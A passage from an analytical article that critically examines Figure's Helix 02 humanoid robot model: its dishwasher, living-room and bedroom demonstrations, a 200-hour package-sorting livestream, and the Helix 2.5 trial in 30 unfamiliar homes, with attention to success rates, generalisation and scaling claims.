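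Despite the praise for Figure, the survey places kitchen cleaning as a whole in its second-lowest category, "Significant limits in lab". No robot had done the full task, which includes washing items and wiping surfaces. Physical Intelligence, for example, had shown a robot wiping surfaces and cleaning a greasy pan, but not the whole dishwasher routine. Rivière and Denain think the dishwasher part alone is approaching the next category, which covers tasks that robots do with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.

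### Another kitchen

Figure had not shown the robot in a second kitchen, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does. Tangermann raised the same doubt and added that a real kitchen might be far messier. GeekPark lists the well-lit show home among the most common complaints about Figure's demonstrations before Helix 2.5.

Helix 02 reportedly trained in the setting where it would work, and Sunday's laundry experiments indicate how much worse such a robot can perform elsewhere. Sunday reports that a version of its model without broad pretraining folded successfully in 96% of trials in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones, with 50 trials for each. With an eighth of the pretraining data, the rates were 100% and 90%. These results are for folding laundry rather than loading a dishwasher, and they come from a company promoting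 its own pretraining. Still, a robot can succeed almost every time in the room where it practised and fail most of the time elsewhere, so a film shot in that room can't show how well it would work in others.

In a new kitchen, the dishwasher may be in a different place, the cupboards may have different handles, the racks may slide differently, and the start button may be on the top edge of the door. Rivière and Denain expect changes in the state of objects, such as dried food on a plate or a dishwasher that is already nearly full, to be harder still. In an empty rack the robot can repeat a practised movement, but in a nearly full one it has to find a gap for the next bowl or move something.

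### Longest and most complex?

Figure believes the run is the "longest horizon, most complex task" that a humanoid has completed autonomously. Later in the same announcement, the company drops both the "we believe" and the limit to humanoids, calling the run the most complex autonomous manipulation sequence demonstrated to date.

In robotics, a task's horizon is roughly how long a sequence of steps it takes to complete. A robot can work for a long time on a short-horizon task by repeating it. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, and Figure's own package film lasted an hour. But those robots repeated a short cycle, and one bad fold does not spoil the next napkin. The kitchen run is much shorter, but its steps depend on earlier ones, since the robot has to empty the racks before refilling them and load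 the machine before starting it.

The broader claim has a serious rival in Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025), published ten weeks before Helix 02. It describes the robot Memo clearing a dining table, emptying food waste, loading a dishwasher and operating it. Sunday called this the most complex task a robot had ever done autonomously, almost the same superlative Figure used.

| | Sunday, Memo, November 2025 | Figure, Helix 02, January 2026 |
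|---|---|---|
| Steps, as the company counts them | 68 interactions, 33 of them unique | 61 actions |
| Objects | 21, including wine glasses, ceramic plates and metal cutlery | Number not disclosed, plastic dishes |
| Distance covered | More than 130 feet (40 m) | Not disclosed |
| Duration | Not disclosed | Four minutes |
| Putting clean dishes away | No | Yes |
| Way of moving | Wheels | Two legs |
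| Success rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The two counts are not directly comparable because Sunday counts "dexterous interactions", while Figure counts "loco-manipulation actions", which may include some walking. Memo's objects were clearly harder to handle, and at one point it held two wine glasses in one hand. Sunday also reports that Memo cleared tables and loaded dishwashers in rented homes it had not trained in, though it received a 3D map of each one. Figure's robot had to balance on two legs, and it unloaded and reloaded the machine. These facts give no good reason to rank the kitchen run above Sunday's, so the broader claim is unsupported.

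The claim about humanoids is much more plausible, if "humanoid" excludes robots on wheels. The other humanoid demonstrations in Rivière and Denain's survey are far simpler than unloading and reloading a dishwasher. A Unitree G1 watered plants but spilled water on the floor, and Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin without having to walk to it. The survey covers only 14 tasks, though, and may have missed a longer humanoid run.

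## Later demonstrations and long public runs of the same model

In the four months after the kitchen film, Figure showed Helix 02 tidying a living room and, with two robots, a bedroom. Both films are short, and Figure did not say how many attempts either took. In May 2026, Figure also livestreamed robots using the model to work at a conveyor belt for 200 hours, so it could not choose the best take.

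### A living room in March

Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room* appeared a little over a month after the model's release. In it, the robot sprays a dirty surface and wipes it hard with a towel, which it throws over its shoulder when it needs its hands free. It scoops blocks from a table into a bin and tosses a pillow onto the couch. It turns a remote control in its hand and presses the button to switch off the TV.

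To pick up toys with both hands, the robot tucks the container under one arm, which has to keep pressing on it while the hand reaches for something else. The fingertip sensors can't register that pressure, so the robot would have to detect a slipping container through its cameras or joint readings. The robot also side-steps between a coffee table and the couch while handling objects, though Figure doesn't give the width of the gap. System 0 apparently has no camera input, so System 1 must choose where the feet go.

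The throw differs from everything in the kitchen film because the robot can't correct it after letting go. In the simplest model, which ignores air resistance and assumes that the pillow lands at the height of its release,

distance = v² × sin(2θ) / g

where v is the release speed and θ the angle. A release 5% too fast sends the pillow about 10% too far, or 15 cm on a throw of 1.5 m. A couch seat is deep enough to forgive that. The throw is therefore good evidence of fast, coordinated arm movement and weak evidence of precision.

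Compared with the kitchen film, this one adds soft objects, a tool that the robot has to squeeze, and furniture close to its legs.

### Two robots and a bed

In the film, two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. According to Figure's *Helix 02 Makes the Bed*, they open doors, hang up clothes, put headphones on a stand, close a book, push an office chair under a desk and throw away rubbish. Then they take opposite sides of the bed and spread and smooth a comforter together.

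Opening a door towards itself is awkward for a two-legged robot, because the door swings into the space where the robot stands. The robot has to press the lever, pull while keeping its balance, and move out of the way. To open the bin for the rubbish, Figure's robot stands on one leg and presses the pedal with the other foot. Researchers had already demonstrated a pedal press in open experiments with other humanoids and reported how often it succeeded, but Figure doesn't provide a success rate.

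The comforter is the hardest object in the film. It has no fixed shape, and whenever one robot pulls, the fabric in front of the other moves. Figure says that no shared planner or central coordinator directs the two robots and that they exchange no messages. Both run the same policy, so the arrangement is roughly

action of robot A = policy (A's cameras and sensors)

action of robot B = policy (B's cameras and sensors)

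Robot A's movements affect robot B only by changing what B senses. Figure says each robot updates its predictions tens of times a second. At 30 updates a second, the other robot's hand, moving at half a metre per second, would travel 1.7 cm between updates, so the robots could adjust to each other quickly enough to handle bedding.

Two robots running the same policy could easily get in each other's way. If both see the same book, both may reach for it. Their different positions and camera views can lead them to act differently, and so can different instructions. Figure hasn't said what instructions the robots received. A person may have divided the work by telling one robot to hang up the clothes and the other to close the book, in which case the robots wouldn't have needed to exchange messages.

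The film can't establish Figure's further claim that each robot infers its partner's intent "from motion alone". Each robot could be responding to the comforter and ignoring its partner, or following a sequence whose timing it learned from recordings of two operators. A simple test would be to delay one robot by ten seconds, or have it pull its side of the comforter the wrong way, and see whether the other adapts. Figure has published neither this test nor a harder one in which a person who behaves unpredictably replaces one of the robots.

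The company believes this is the first time a single learned network has controlled several humanoids as they walk and handle objects together. Two Figure robots had already put away groceries in February 2025 using the same model weights, but that model didn't control their legs. Adding walking is an advance on that demonstration, whether or not the robots infer each other's intent.

### Did each chore need only new data?

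Figure claims that Helix 02 learned both rooms "just by adding new data". It says it needed no new algorithms or special-case engineering for the living room, but for the bedroom it says only that the "core algorithm" did not change, so other parts of the system could have changed.

The claim is plausible. Figure reported the same thing about towel folding in 2025, and academic groups routinely train one design on several chores. If the claim is true, most of the effort in adding a new chore goes into recording it.

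But collecting data can take a lot of work, including engineering. The open experiments on whole-body control used from 40 to 1,300 recordings per task, and Figure has given no number for either room. Engineers also have to choose which recordings to keep, which made a large difference in Figure's early package work. System 0 further complicates the claim, because to teach it stairs Figure had to build simulated staircases rather than record more chores. Balancing on one leg at a pedal bin may have needed no such work, but Figure hasn't said.

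Figure's progress in 2025 also didn't always come from data alone. Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain* describes an update that gave the package-sorting model short-term memory and a sense of force. Futurism's *Sorting Packages* reports that the updated robot spent just over four seconds on a package, a second less than before, and turned 95% of labels the right way. At least some of that gain probably came from the new inputs. The update predates Helix 02, so it doesn't contradict the 2026 claim, but it is a reason to ask for details.

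There is better evidence that data can matter a great deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots completed 56% of attempts in Figure's later trial of Helix 2.5, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's human-behaviour dataset. However, that dataset differs from a set of recordings of one chore.

To let outsiders check the claim for Helix 02, Figure would have to publish at least:

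- the network design and training settings used for the kitchen, living room and bedroom, with every change to any of the three layers
- the hours recorded for each chore, the rooms they came from and the share that engineers discarded
- whether one set of weights does all the chores
- success counts for each chore, including the kitchen run after the model had learned the bedroom

The last item matters because neural networks often get worse at old tasks when engineers train them on new ones. If a model could no longer do kitchen tasks after being trained on bedroom tasks, videos filmed before and after that training would still show it succeeding in both rooms.

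### Eight days at a conveyor

The package run began on 13 May 2026, after the roboticist Scott Walter challenged Figure to show what its robot could do. The company planned one eight-hour shift, but the run lasted 200 hours and the robots handled 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

A robot had to find the barcode on each package, pick the package up and place it barcode-down on a belt. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, drawing on a Business Insider report, describes one robot working while two others stood on chargers behind it. When the working robot ran low on power, it signalled for a replacement and walked to a wireless charger.

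The counts come from news reports. *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* (Ticong, 2026) gives the earliest, and *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) gives the next three. The 50-hour count comes from a Bloomberg interview with Adcock, carried in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026). The last column is the time divided by the count.

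| Hours | Packages | Seconds per package | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Over 22,000 | 2.8 | Ticong |
| 24 | Over 28,000 | 3.1 | Jungco |
| 30 | Over 38,000 | 2.8 | Jungco |
| 40 | Over 50,000 | 2.9 | Jungco |
| About 50 | Close to 60,000 | 3.0 | The Star |
| 200 | 249,560 | 2.9 | heise online |

The early counts are rounded, so the small differences between them mean little. The robots still averaged about 2.9 seconds per package over the final 150 hours, with no sign of slowing down. That is well below the four seconds Figure reported in 2025, although the packages and layout may have differed.

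Adcock gave the battery cycle as four hours, which implies around 50 handovers in 200 hours. Some swaps came sooner. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, posted in a robotics club's online group, Timm (2026) noted swaps after about an hour on the first day and guessed that the robots needed to recharge or cool down. Sorting involved little walking, so the robots' repeated walks to and from the belt during handovers are the run's main public evidence of how Helix 02 controls the legs.

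The packages were less varied than the total suggests. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the conveyor was a loop and the same packages kept coming around. The run therefore tested whether the robots could keep handling a fixed set of objects, rather than the new ones they would handle all day in a warehouse.

### What counted as a failure

Adcock reported no failures in the 200 hours, but not every package was placed correctly. heise online mentions packages that a robot dropped or placed badly, and Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the conveyor. Timm found the robot almost perfect with soft packages but saw many boxes with the label facing sideways, which makes sense because a box has six faces and a flat bag has only two.

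Figure published no error count for the run. In the Bloomberg interview, Adcock said the goal was a 90% success rate in flipping packages for the scanner. If that rate applied to every package, about 25,000 of the 249,560 would have been wrongly oriented. It may apply only to packages that need flipping, which would explain why the goal is lower than the 95% Figure had reported a year earlier.

The robots could also run into problems that didn't count as failures. Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure* (2026) quotes a post in which Adcock said that Helix resets itself when a robot is stuck or its policy is "out of distribution", meaning in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Figure hasn't explained how the robot detects these situations or how many resets occurred.

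A robot with a fault could also walk away for maintenance while another took its place. Reports usually mention three robots, and viewers named the first three Bob, Frank and Gary. A fourth, Rose, replaced Frank on the second day, and Timm could find no explanation for the change. According to heise online, the three robots at the end were Bob, Jim and Rose. At least four robots took part, or five if that list is right.

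"No failures" is best understood as a statement about the workstation, which always had a working robot. On that reading it is still a good result. If stoppages happen at random and on average once every T hours, then

chance of none in 200 hours = exp(−200 / T)

This falls to 5% when T is 67 hours, so at 95% confidence the station would average at least 67 hours, or nearly three days, between stoppages. The calculation doesn't apply to a single robot, since spare machines could hide any number of individual faults.

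### The race against an intern

On 17 May, with the stream still running, Figure had an intern named Aime sort packages alongside the robots for ten hours. Aime won, sorting 12,924 packages to the robots' 12,732, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026). The 192-package gap is about nine minutes of robot work. The robots had briefly led around the fifth hour, after Aime took a bathroom break, according to ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026).

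Figure reported averages of 2.79 seconds per package for Aime and 2.83 for the robots. Aime's average includes lunch and breaks, since it equals the full ten hours divided by the 12,924 packages Aime sorted. If the time off totaled an hour, Aime took about 2.5 seconds per package while working. The robots nearly matched a person's output over a shift mainly because they could swap places and keep going. Aime, who finished with a sore forearm, was an intern and the only person tested, so the result may not hold for human sorters in general.

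The contest also counted packages without regard to accuracy. Neither total reflects how many barcodes ended up facing down, so a less accurate sorter could win. A warehouse would have to handle each package with a misplaced label again.

### The dispute over autonomy

Many viewers suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely. At one point a robot seemed to touch its head, which some took as a sign that an operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages.

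Anyone with the recording can check whether the gesture occurs at every turn, but the result would be poor evidence for either side. A policy trained on teleoperated recordings can pick up its operators' habits, so a humanlike gesture could come from a live operator or from the training recordings.

TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* found the headset theory unconvincing and added that Figure had no reason to lie. That argument is weak, since Figure has a lot to gain from an impressive run. The robots' pace is a better argument against the theory. Remote operators usually work more slowly than they would with their own hands, and these operators would have had to nearly match Aime for ten hours. A team working in shifts might manage that, but an autonomous policy is the simpler explanation.

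The length of the stream also made some kinds of deception harder. Timm said on the first day that Figure would have been wise to record the stream in advance, but partly withdrew the comment as the run approached 24 hours. Jungco notes, however, that the results come from Figure's own broadcast and that nobody independently audited them. An outside engineer could have settled whether the robots were remotely controlled by watching them work with their wireless links switched off. Figure says the model ran entirely on the robots' own computers, so switching off the links shouldn't have affected the sorting.

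### Range and endurance

The room films show that Helix 02 can learn many kinds of movement. In the bedroom, for example, the robots do about ten different things, most of them once. The livestream of the package run shows that a robot can repeat one kind of movement every three seconds for days. Neither shows that a robot could tidy a bedroom every morning for a month.

Outsiders could estimate the error rate from the livestream, provided that the camera showed the labels clearly. Checking 1,000 packages chosen at random from the whole run would take about 48 minutes of footage. If 5% of them were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The news reports contain only impressions. Viewers can't estimate a success rate for the bedroom demonstration because Figure released only one run.

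Neither the demonstrations nor the long public runs measure how well the model performs in a new place. The packages circulated at Figure's headquarters, and Figure reportedly trained Helix 02 on data from the places where it would work. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations by December 2026.

Specialists disagreed about how much the long run proved. Howard was impressed by its length but said the robots still looked like a "science project" because they did only one small part of a logistics job. Asked about the run, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the rival Agility Robotics, said, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to Agility's Digit robots, which work for customers including Amazon and GXO. Hurst is a competitor, but paid work at a customer's site is a harder test than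 handling a loop of packages at Figure's headquarters.

Figure began such a test a few weeks later. On 30 June it announced that Figure 03 robots running Helix 02 had arrived at BMW's Spartanburg plant, according to 凤凰网's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026). Their job is to move parts from containers into the right slots and to pull heavy carts along the line. Carts, bins and parts never arrive in exactly the same position, so the robots have to adjust their feet and hands as they work. The older Figure 02 had run for more than 1,250 hours at the same plant, over six times as long as the livestream, and loaded one part about every 50 seconds. The 凤凰网 report gives no comparable numbers for Figure 03.

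## The counted trial in 30 homes and what it revealed about Helix 02

In September 2026, Figure published the results of a trial of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 homes where the company had collected no training data. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts at three chores, or 56%. Figure's films of Helix 02 had not included a count of successes and failures. Figure's comparison of the two models also revealed more about how Helix 02 had learned its chores than the January announcement had.

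### The rules

In the rented Bay Area homes, the robots used the sofas, beds and tables already there, while Figure chose the toys, towels and bedding beforehand. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, an AI model compared these objects with the task-specific data used to teach the robot each chore. People then reviewed the result to make sure there was no overlap.

Figure calls the trial zero-shot because the homes and objects were new, though the chores were not. Figure had adapted one base model to each chore with recordings from other places, producing three policies. Each policy kept the same weights in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use results from the trial to choose which version to test.

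| Chore | Starting point | What counted as complete | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 13 to 15 toys scattered on the floor, sofa and tables | Every toy in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Four towels at random angles, with creases | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Bedding in disarray | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

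There was no partial credit. If the robot folded four towels and left one on the table, the whole attempt failed. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure.

The time limits were generous. Robots had up to 12 minutes for four towels, and the one in Figure's film needed just over five, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Few attempts should have failed just because the robot worked slowly, though one that kept retrying could run out of time.

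Figure says the evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). In a blind evaluation, the people grading an attempt normally don't know which policy is controlling the robot. Blinding matters here because people scattered the toys by hand and could have unintentionally given one policy easier layouts. However, Figure ran the trial itself and chose the homes.

### The results

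Figure tested two policies for each chore, 140 times each. Both had the same design and training settings and learned from the same task-specific data, but one started from random weights and the other from a model that Figure had already trained on Index, its large collection of recorded human activity.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
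| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports 9% for the policies without Index, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%, so news reports differ. For example, IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) gives 8%, and 华尔街见闻 gives 9%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

Toys had the lowest success rate partly because each attempt involved the most objects. If a typical attempt had 14 toys and each was equally likely to go wrong, a 40% success rate would mean the robot put away about 94% of toys. The policy without Index would have put away about 81%. For towels, the same calculation gives 89% with Index and 54% without it. To finish 90% of toy attempts, the robot would have to put away more than 99% of toys, which means cutting its failure rate per toy to about an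 eighth of its current level.

Completing whole chores matters more to a household. If the three results were independent, a robot asked to do all three chores every morning would finish them all on about one day in six (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40 ≈ 0.17).

### How precise is 56%?

If all 420 attempts were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) ≈ 0.047

or about 5 percentage points, which gives a range of 52% to 61%. For a single chore, with 140 attempts, the margin is about 8 points.

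But attempts in the same home share a bed, a sofa, the lighting and the space to walk. If the gap between the bed and the wall is too narrow for the robot, it will probably fail there every time, and the fifth failure adds little to what the first one showed. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of attempts:

effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of attempts per home, 14, and r measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, the 420 attempts carry as much information as 420 / 3.6, or about 117, independent ones, and the margin grows to 9 points, for a range of 47% to 65%. If every home gave either all successes or all failures, the trial would carry as much information as 30 independent attempts, with a margin of 18 points.

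Even then, chance could not explain the gap between 8% and 56%. The uncertainty matters more for predicting how the robot would do in the next home, which requires results for each home. Since 140 attempts at a chore can't be divided equally among 30 homes, some homes must have had more attempts than others.

爱范儿 writes that Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed in the launch video that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. That is a low bar, because even with an 80% failure rate in a given home, the robot would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

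The choice of homes also limits the result. GeekPark's article says they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 points out that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the sofa. Both are impressions from video, but a home with children and pets would probably be harder for the robot than a rental that only Figure was using.

### Index

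Index consists of recordings that people make of their own activities and upload through a phone app. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it first tried to buy such data, but that vendors could not supply enough or meet its standards for variety and quality. Figure's Project Go-Big was a forerunner of Index.

Figure opened the app quietly in May 2026 and relaunched it as Index on 25 August. By then people in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos, according to 爱范儿, and Figure had paid them $15 million. Fox writes that more than 90,000 people now contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That comes to about 50,400 hours a day. Before training, Figure filters the uploads, checks them for cheating, removes duplicates, rebalances the mix of activities and adds written descriptions.

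The variety of the training data is probably as useful as its volume. Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours. A network trained on many bedrooms is less likely to rely on the details of one.

Figure also says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. This is good evidence that Figure did not build the dataset around the trial, but the model may still have seen many hours of each chore. If uploads have a similar mix, a chore at the 1.90% limit would account for about 960 hours of a single day's recordings, before filtering. The first Helix learned from about 500 hours in total, though those were robot recordings, which teach a robot more directly than videos of people.

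The check for overlapping objects seems to have covered only the task-specific data, so a common brand of towel could have appeared in Index. "Never seen" is therefore a little too strong for the objects. Such an overlap would matter little for the comparison with Helix 02, whose training depended on recordings from the same rooms.

### What Figure disclosed about Helix 02

In September, Figure said that Helix 02 had learned from data collected where the robot would work. According to 华尔街见闻, this applied to both the package sorting and the dishwasher run. In January, Figure had claimed "generalization across the fleet" only for the balance controller, and the phrase referred to different robots, not different homes.

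A policy trained in one kitchen can rely on facts that hold only there. For instance, it may learn that the plate cupboard is two steps to the left of the dishwasher without learning to recognise a plate cupboard. In another home, that would send the robot to the wrong place, so after delivering a robot with Helix 02 to a household, Figure would have had to record the chore again there.

This was common practice. Physical Intelligence wrote in 2025 that impressive robot demonstrations were typically designed for one environment, "often with data collected in the test scene or very similar settings".

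The two models also started differently. Helix 02 began as a ready-made vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5 began with random weights and was trained first on Index alone. The policies that scored 8% had neither Index nor Helix 02's initial knowledge of images and text, so their score is a poor estimate of how Helix 02 would do in an unfamiliar home. In experiments by Hu and colleagues on another humanoid, a network trained on images and text made more progress than one that started from random weights. Helix 02 might have done better than 8% in the 30 homes, but Figure has reported no such test.

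For the same reason, the trial shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the pretraining Helix 02 had. A fair test would add a third policy that started from a vision-language model and learned from the same task-specific data.

### Half the data for the same success

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with one Helix 02 policy for the same chore. It had trained the older policy on data from the place where it tested the robot. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate in the unfamiliar homes with half as much task-specific data. Figure describes this as extending a behaviour's range 30-fold with half the data.

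News reports on the comparison give neither Helix 02's success rate nor the name of the chore. If the chore was one of the three in the trial, and "comparable" means close to the rate in the 30 homes, then Helix 02 succeeded roughly 40% of the time with toys, 62% with towels or 67% with the bed. This is an inference, and the grading may have differed, but it is the nearest thing to a success rate for Helix 02 on a household chore. It would mean that the robot failed about a third or more of its attempts even where it had practised, which was not apparent from the January and March films.

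The estimate can't be applied to the dishwasher, a task with its own data and many more steps.

The "half the data" claim is also hard to interpret because the reports don't specify whether Figure counted hours, recordings or something else. The claim covers only task-specific data, not Index, which grows by tens of thousands of hours a day, so Helix 2.5 almost certainly learned from far more data in total. That may still be worthwhile, because Figure pays for Index once and can reuse it for every chore, while site recordings serve only one home. The two models also had different starting points and perhaps differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Index the way the 8% and 56% results do.

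The 30-fold increase is in the number of homes tested, from one to 30. In many of those homes, the robot failed nearly as often as it succeeded.

### Physical Intelligence's tests in unseen homes

Seventeen months earlier, Physical Intelligence had tested its π0.5 model in homes outside the training data, where it controlled two-armed robots on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The company varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

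That result supports Figure's explanation of why Helix 2.5 improved. Both companies found that experience from many other places could replace recordings from the home itself. Physical Intelligence relied partly on robots working in many homes, and Figure on people filming themselves. Sunday's laundry experiments with broad pretraining suggest the same thing.

The two companies' scores can't be compared directly because Physical Intelligence gave partial credit. A robot that put away 13 of 14 toys would have scored 93% under that kind of scoring and zero under Figure's. Figure's robot was also harder to control than one with a wheeled base, which can't topple while the arms reach across a bed, although it needs more open floor. Figure's claim to be first is plausible if it means whole-body chores by a legged humanoid in this many unfamiliar homes, but not if it means household robots in general.

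A later Physical Intelligence model follows instructions in unseen environments, including for jobs that involve several steps and various kitchen appliances. It can also transfer a skill between robots, so a robot can fold laundry even when the training data has no recordings of that robot doing it. Helix 2.5 has shown neither ability. It ran on one type of robot, and each of its three chores needed its own data and policy.

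### Prediction error and finished chores

Figure's plans depend on whether more data from Index will keep improving the robot. To test this, it trained four models on increasingly large portions of the dataset, each twice the size of the previous one and containing all of it. It kept the model size and the task-specific data the same. Figure then measured how well each model predicted the robot's next action in recordings that weren't used for training.

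The error fell with each doubling. Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its error using only the three smaller ones. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models. If the error had dropped from 0.50 to 0.40, for example, the prediction would have missed by about 0.0005.

Machine-learning researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. A common form is

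error = a + b / (amount of data)ᶜ

where a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the results. Three constants can usually match three smoothly falling points exactly. If Figure used a curve like this, the largest model was its only real test. It passed that test very well, but one more point can't show how far the curve continues. Figure plans to expand data collection 100-fold, which is between six and seven further doublings, and the experiment covered three.

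Action-prediction error also differs from success at chores. To measure it, researchers show the model a recorded scene, have it predict one action, and then show it the next recorded scene regardless of its prediction. In a home, each action changes what the robot encounters next. If its hand closes a centimetre short of a towel, the towel stays where it was, and the robot has to deal with a situation that may be absent from the recordings.

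The error is also an average, and most moments in folding a towel are easy to predict because the arms are continuing a movement. Success may depend on the fraction of a second when two fingers close on one layer of cloth instead of two. A model can lower its average error by predicting the easy moments slightly better and still fail at the difficult one. It can also have a high error for a harmless reason, for example if it starts on the left side of the bed and the person in the recording started on the right.

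Prediction error and the number of chores finished are probably related, since the model with Index finished far more chores. But the reports on the trial give success rates only with and without Index, not for the three smaller portions. Running all four models through the same 420 attempts would show whether finished chores rise as smoothly as prediction error falls. That would take 1,680 attempts, twice as many as Figure has already made.

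华尔街见闻 adds that Figure varied only the amount of data, so the result does not show that a larger model would do better. The company is still preparing to scale up both data and computing. Fox reports that it has committed $3.5 billion to computing infrastructure and that the first of up to 100,000 NVIDIA processors is due in the second half of 2027.

### The dispute over 56%

Tony Zhao of Sunday pointed out that the robot had failed almost half the time. He wrote that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability. GeekPark, which reported his criticism, explains that the 183 failures matter because a robot in a home may handle fragile things near children and pets. Someone also has to check on an unreliable robot every time it tries to make the bed.

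Zhao's company, Sunday, is a rival whose robot had folded 99.1% of garments successfully. GeekPark rightly warns against comparing that with Figure's 62% for towels, because each of Figure's attempts involved four towels and a basket. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. That narrows the gap, but it doesn't account for the added difficulty of working in 30 unfamiliar homes rather than folding at one spot.

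Figure could reply that its rules counted small mistakes as complete failures, even though a living room with one toy left on the floor is much tidier than before. This is a fair point about usefulness but a weaker one about safety, because the total doesn't separate a missed toy from an attempt that a person had to stop. A breakdown of the 183 failures would either resolve much of Zhao's objection or confirm it.

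Nikolai Ensslen went further, arguing that Figure's success rates prove imitation learning does not generalise, though he praised the company for publishing them. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, which rules out a robot that fails 44% of its attempts. Ensslen co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid systems, so he too has a commercial interest.

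That definition combines reliability and generalisation, which the trial can partly separate. A robot that completes 60% of its attempts where it trained and 56% elsewhere generalises well but is unreliable everywhere. If its success rate instead drops from 99% to 56%, it is reliable where it trained but generalises badly. The success rate elsewhere is 56% in both cases, so that figure alone can't establish Ensslen's claim.

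The comparison with and without Index also counts against his argument. Both sets of policies learned from the same task-specific data, but those with Index succeeded almost seven times as often in homes where neither set had trained. Learning from examples may have limits, but this result shows that some sets of examples clearly generalise better than others.

GeekPark sets out a stronger version of Ensslen's objection. Index may have widened the range of situations the model can imitate without giving it any understanding of the task, so it would still fail outside that range. The robot's recoveries are some evidence against this. When it failed to pick something up, it sometimes stepped back, changed its stance and tried again, or walked round to the other side of the bed. But people do the same in recordings, and the model could have learned these corrections by copying them. A better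 test would be a chore absent from both Index and the task-specific data, but the trial did not include one.

The most useful missing number is Helix 2.5's success rate, measured under the same rules, in the rooms where Figure recorded its task-specific data. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 suggests that practising on site would not raise the rate much. If so, Ensslen is wrong about generalisation, and Zhao is right that the robot's main problem is reliability. It would also mean that Helix 02 had the same problem in the places where Figure filmed it.

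## Household chores against acrobatics: how Helix 02 was received

When Figure released Helix 02, the best-known videos of humanoid robots showed backflips and kung fu, and several journalists judged the new model against them. Tangermann, writing in Futurism that week, found other companies' acrobatics impressive but of little practical use, and was glad that one robot maker had chosen housework over martial arts. Tangermann also warned against reading too much into a video shot on a controlled stage.

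Two days after the release, Ngo reported Figure's claim that most other humanoids rely on preplanned motions. The Decoder also attributed this claim to Figure, and its reservations were instead about the missing error rates and the plastic dishes. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (2026), published on 13 February, was the most enthusiastic, describing Figure as moving away from "choreographed stunts" towards robots that can think for themselves. Tangermann, The Decoder and eWeek quoted no roboticists from outside the company.

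Specialists took longer to respond. Epoch AI praised the dishwasher run in its February survey, and in June several roboticists discussed videos of humanoid robots in general in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*. Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, suggested checking whether the company states that the robot was autonomous, whether the robot had practised in the same place, and how fast the video is playing. Figure's kitchen video does well on the first check because the company explicitly rules out teleoperation, but badly on the second because Helix 02 reportedly trained in the place where it was filmed. Figure says the run lasted four minutes, so viewers can check the playback speed by timing the video.

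### Kung fu on television, cartwheels in the laboratory

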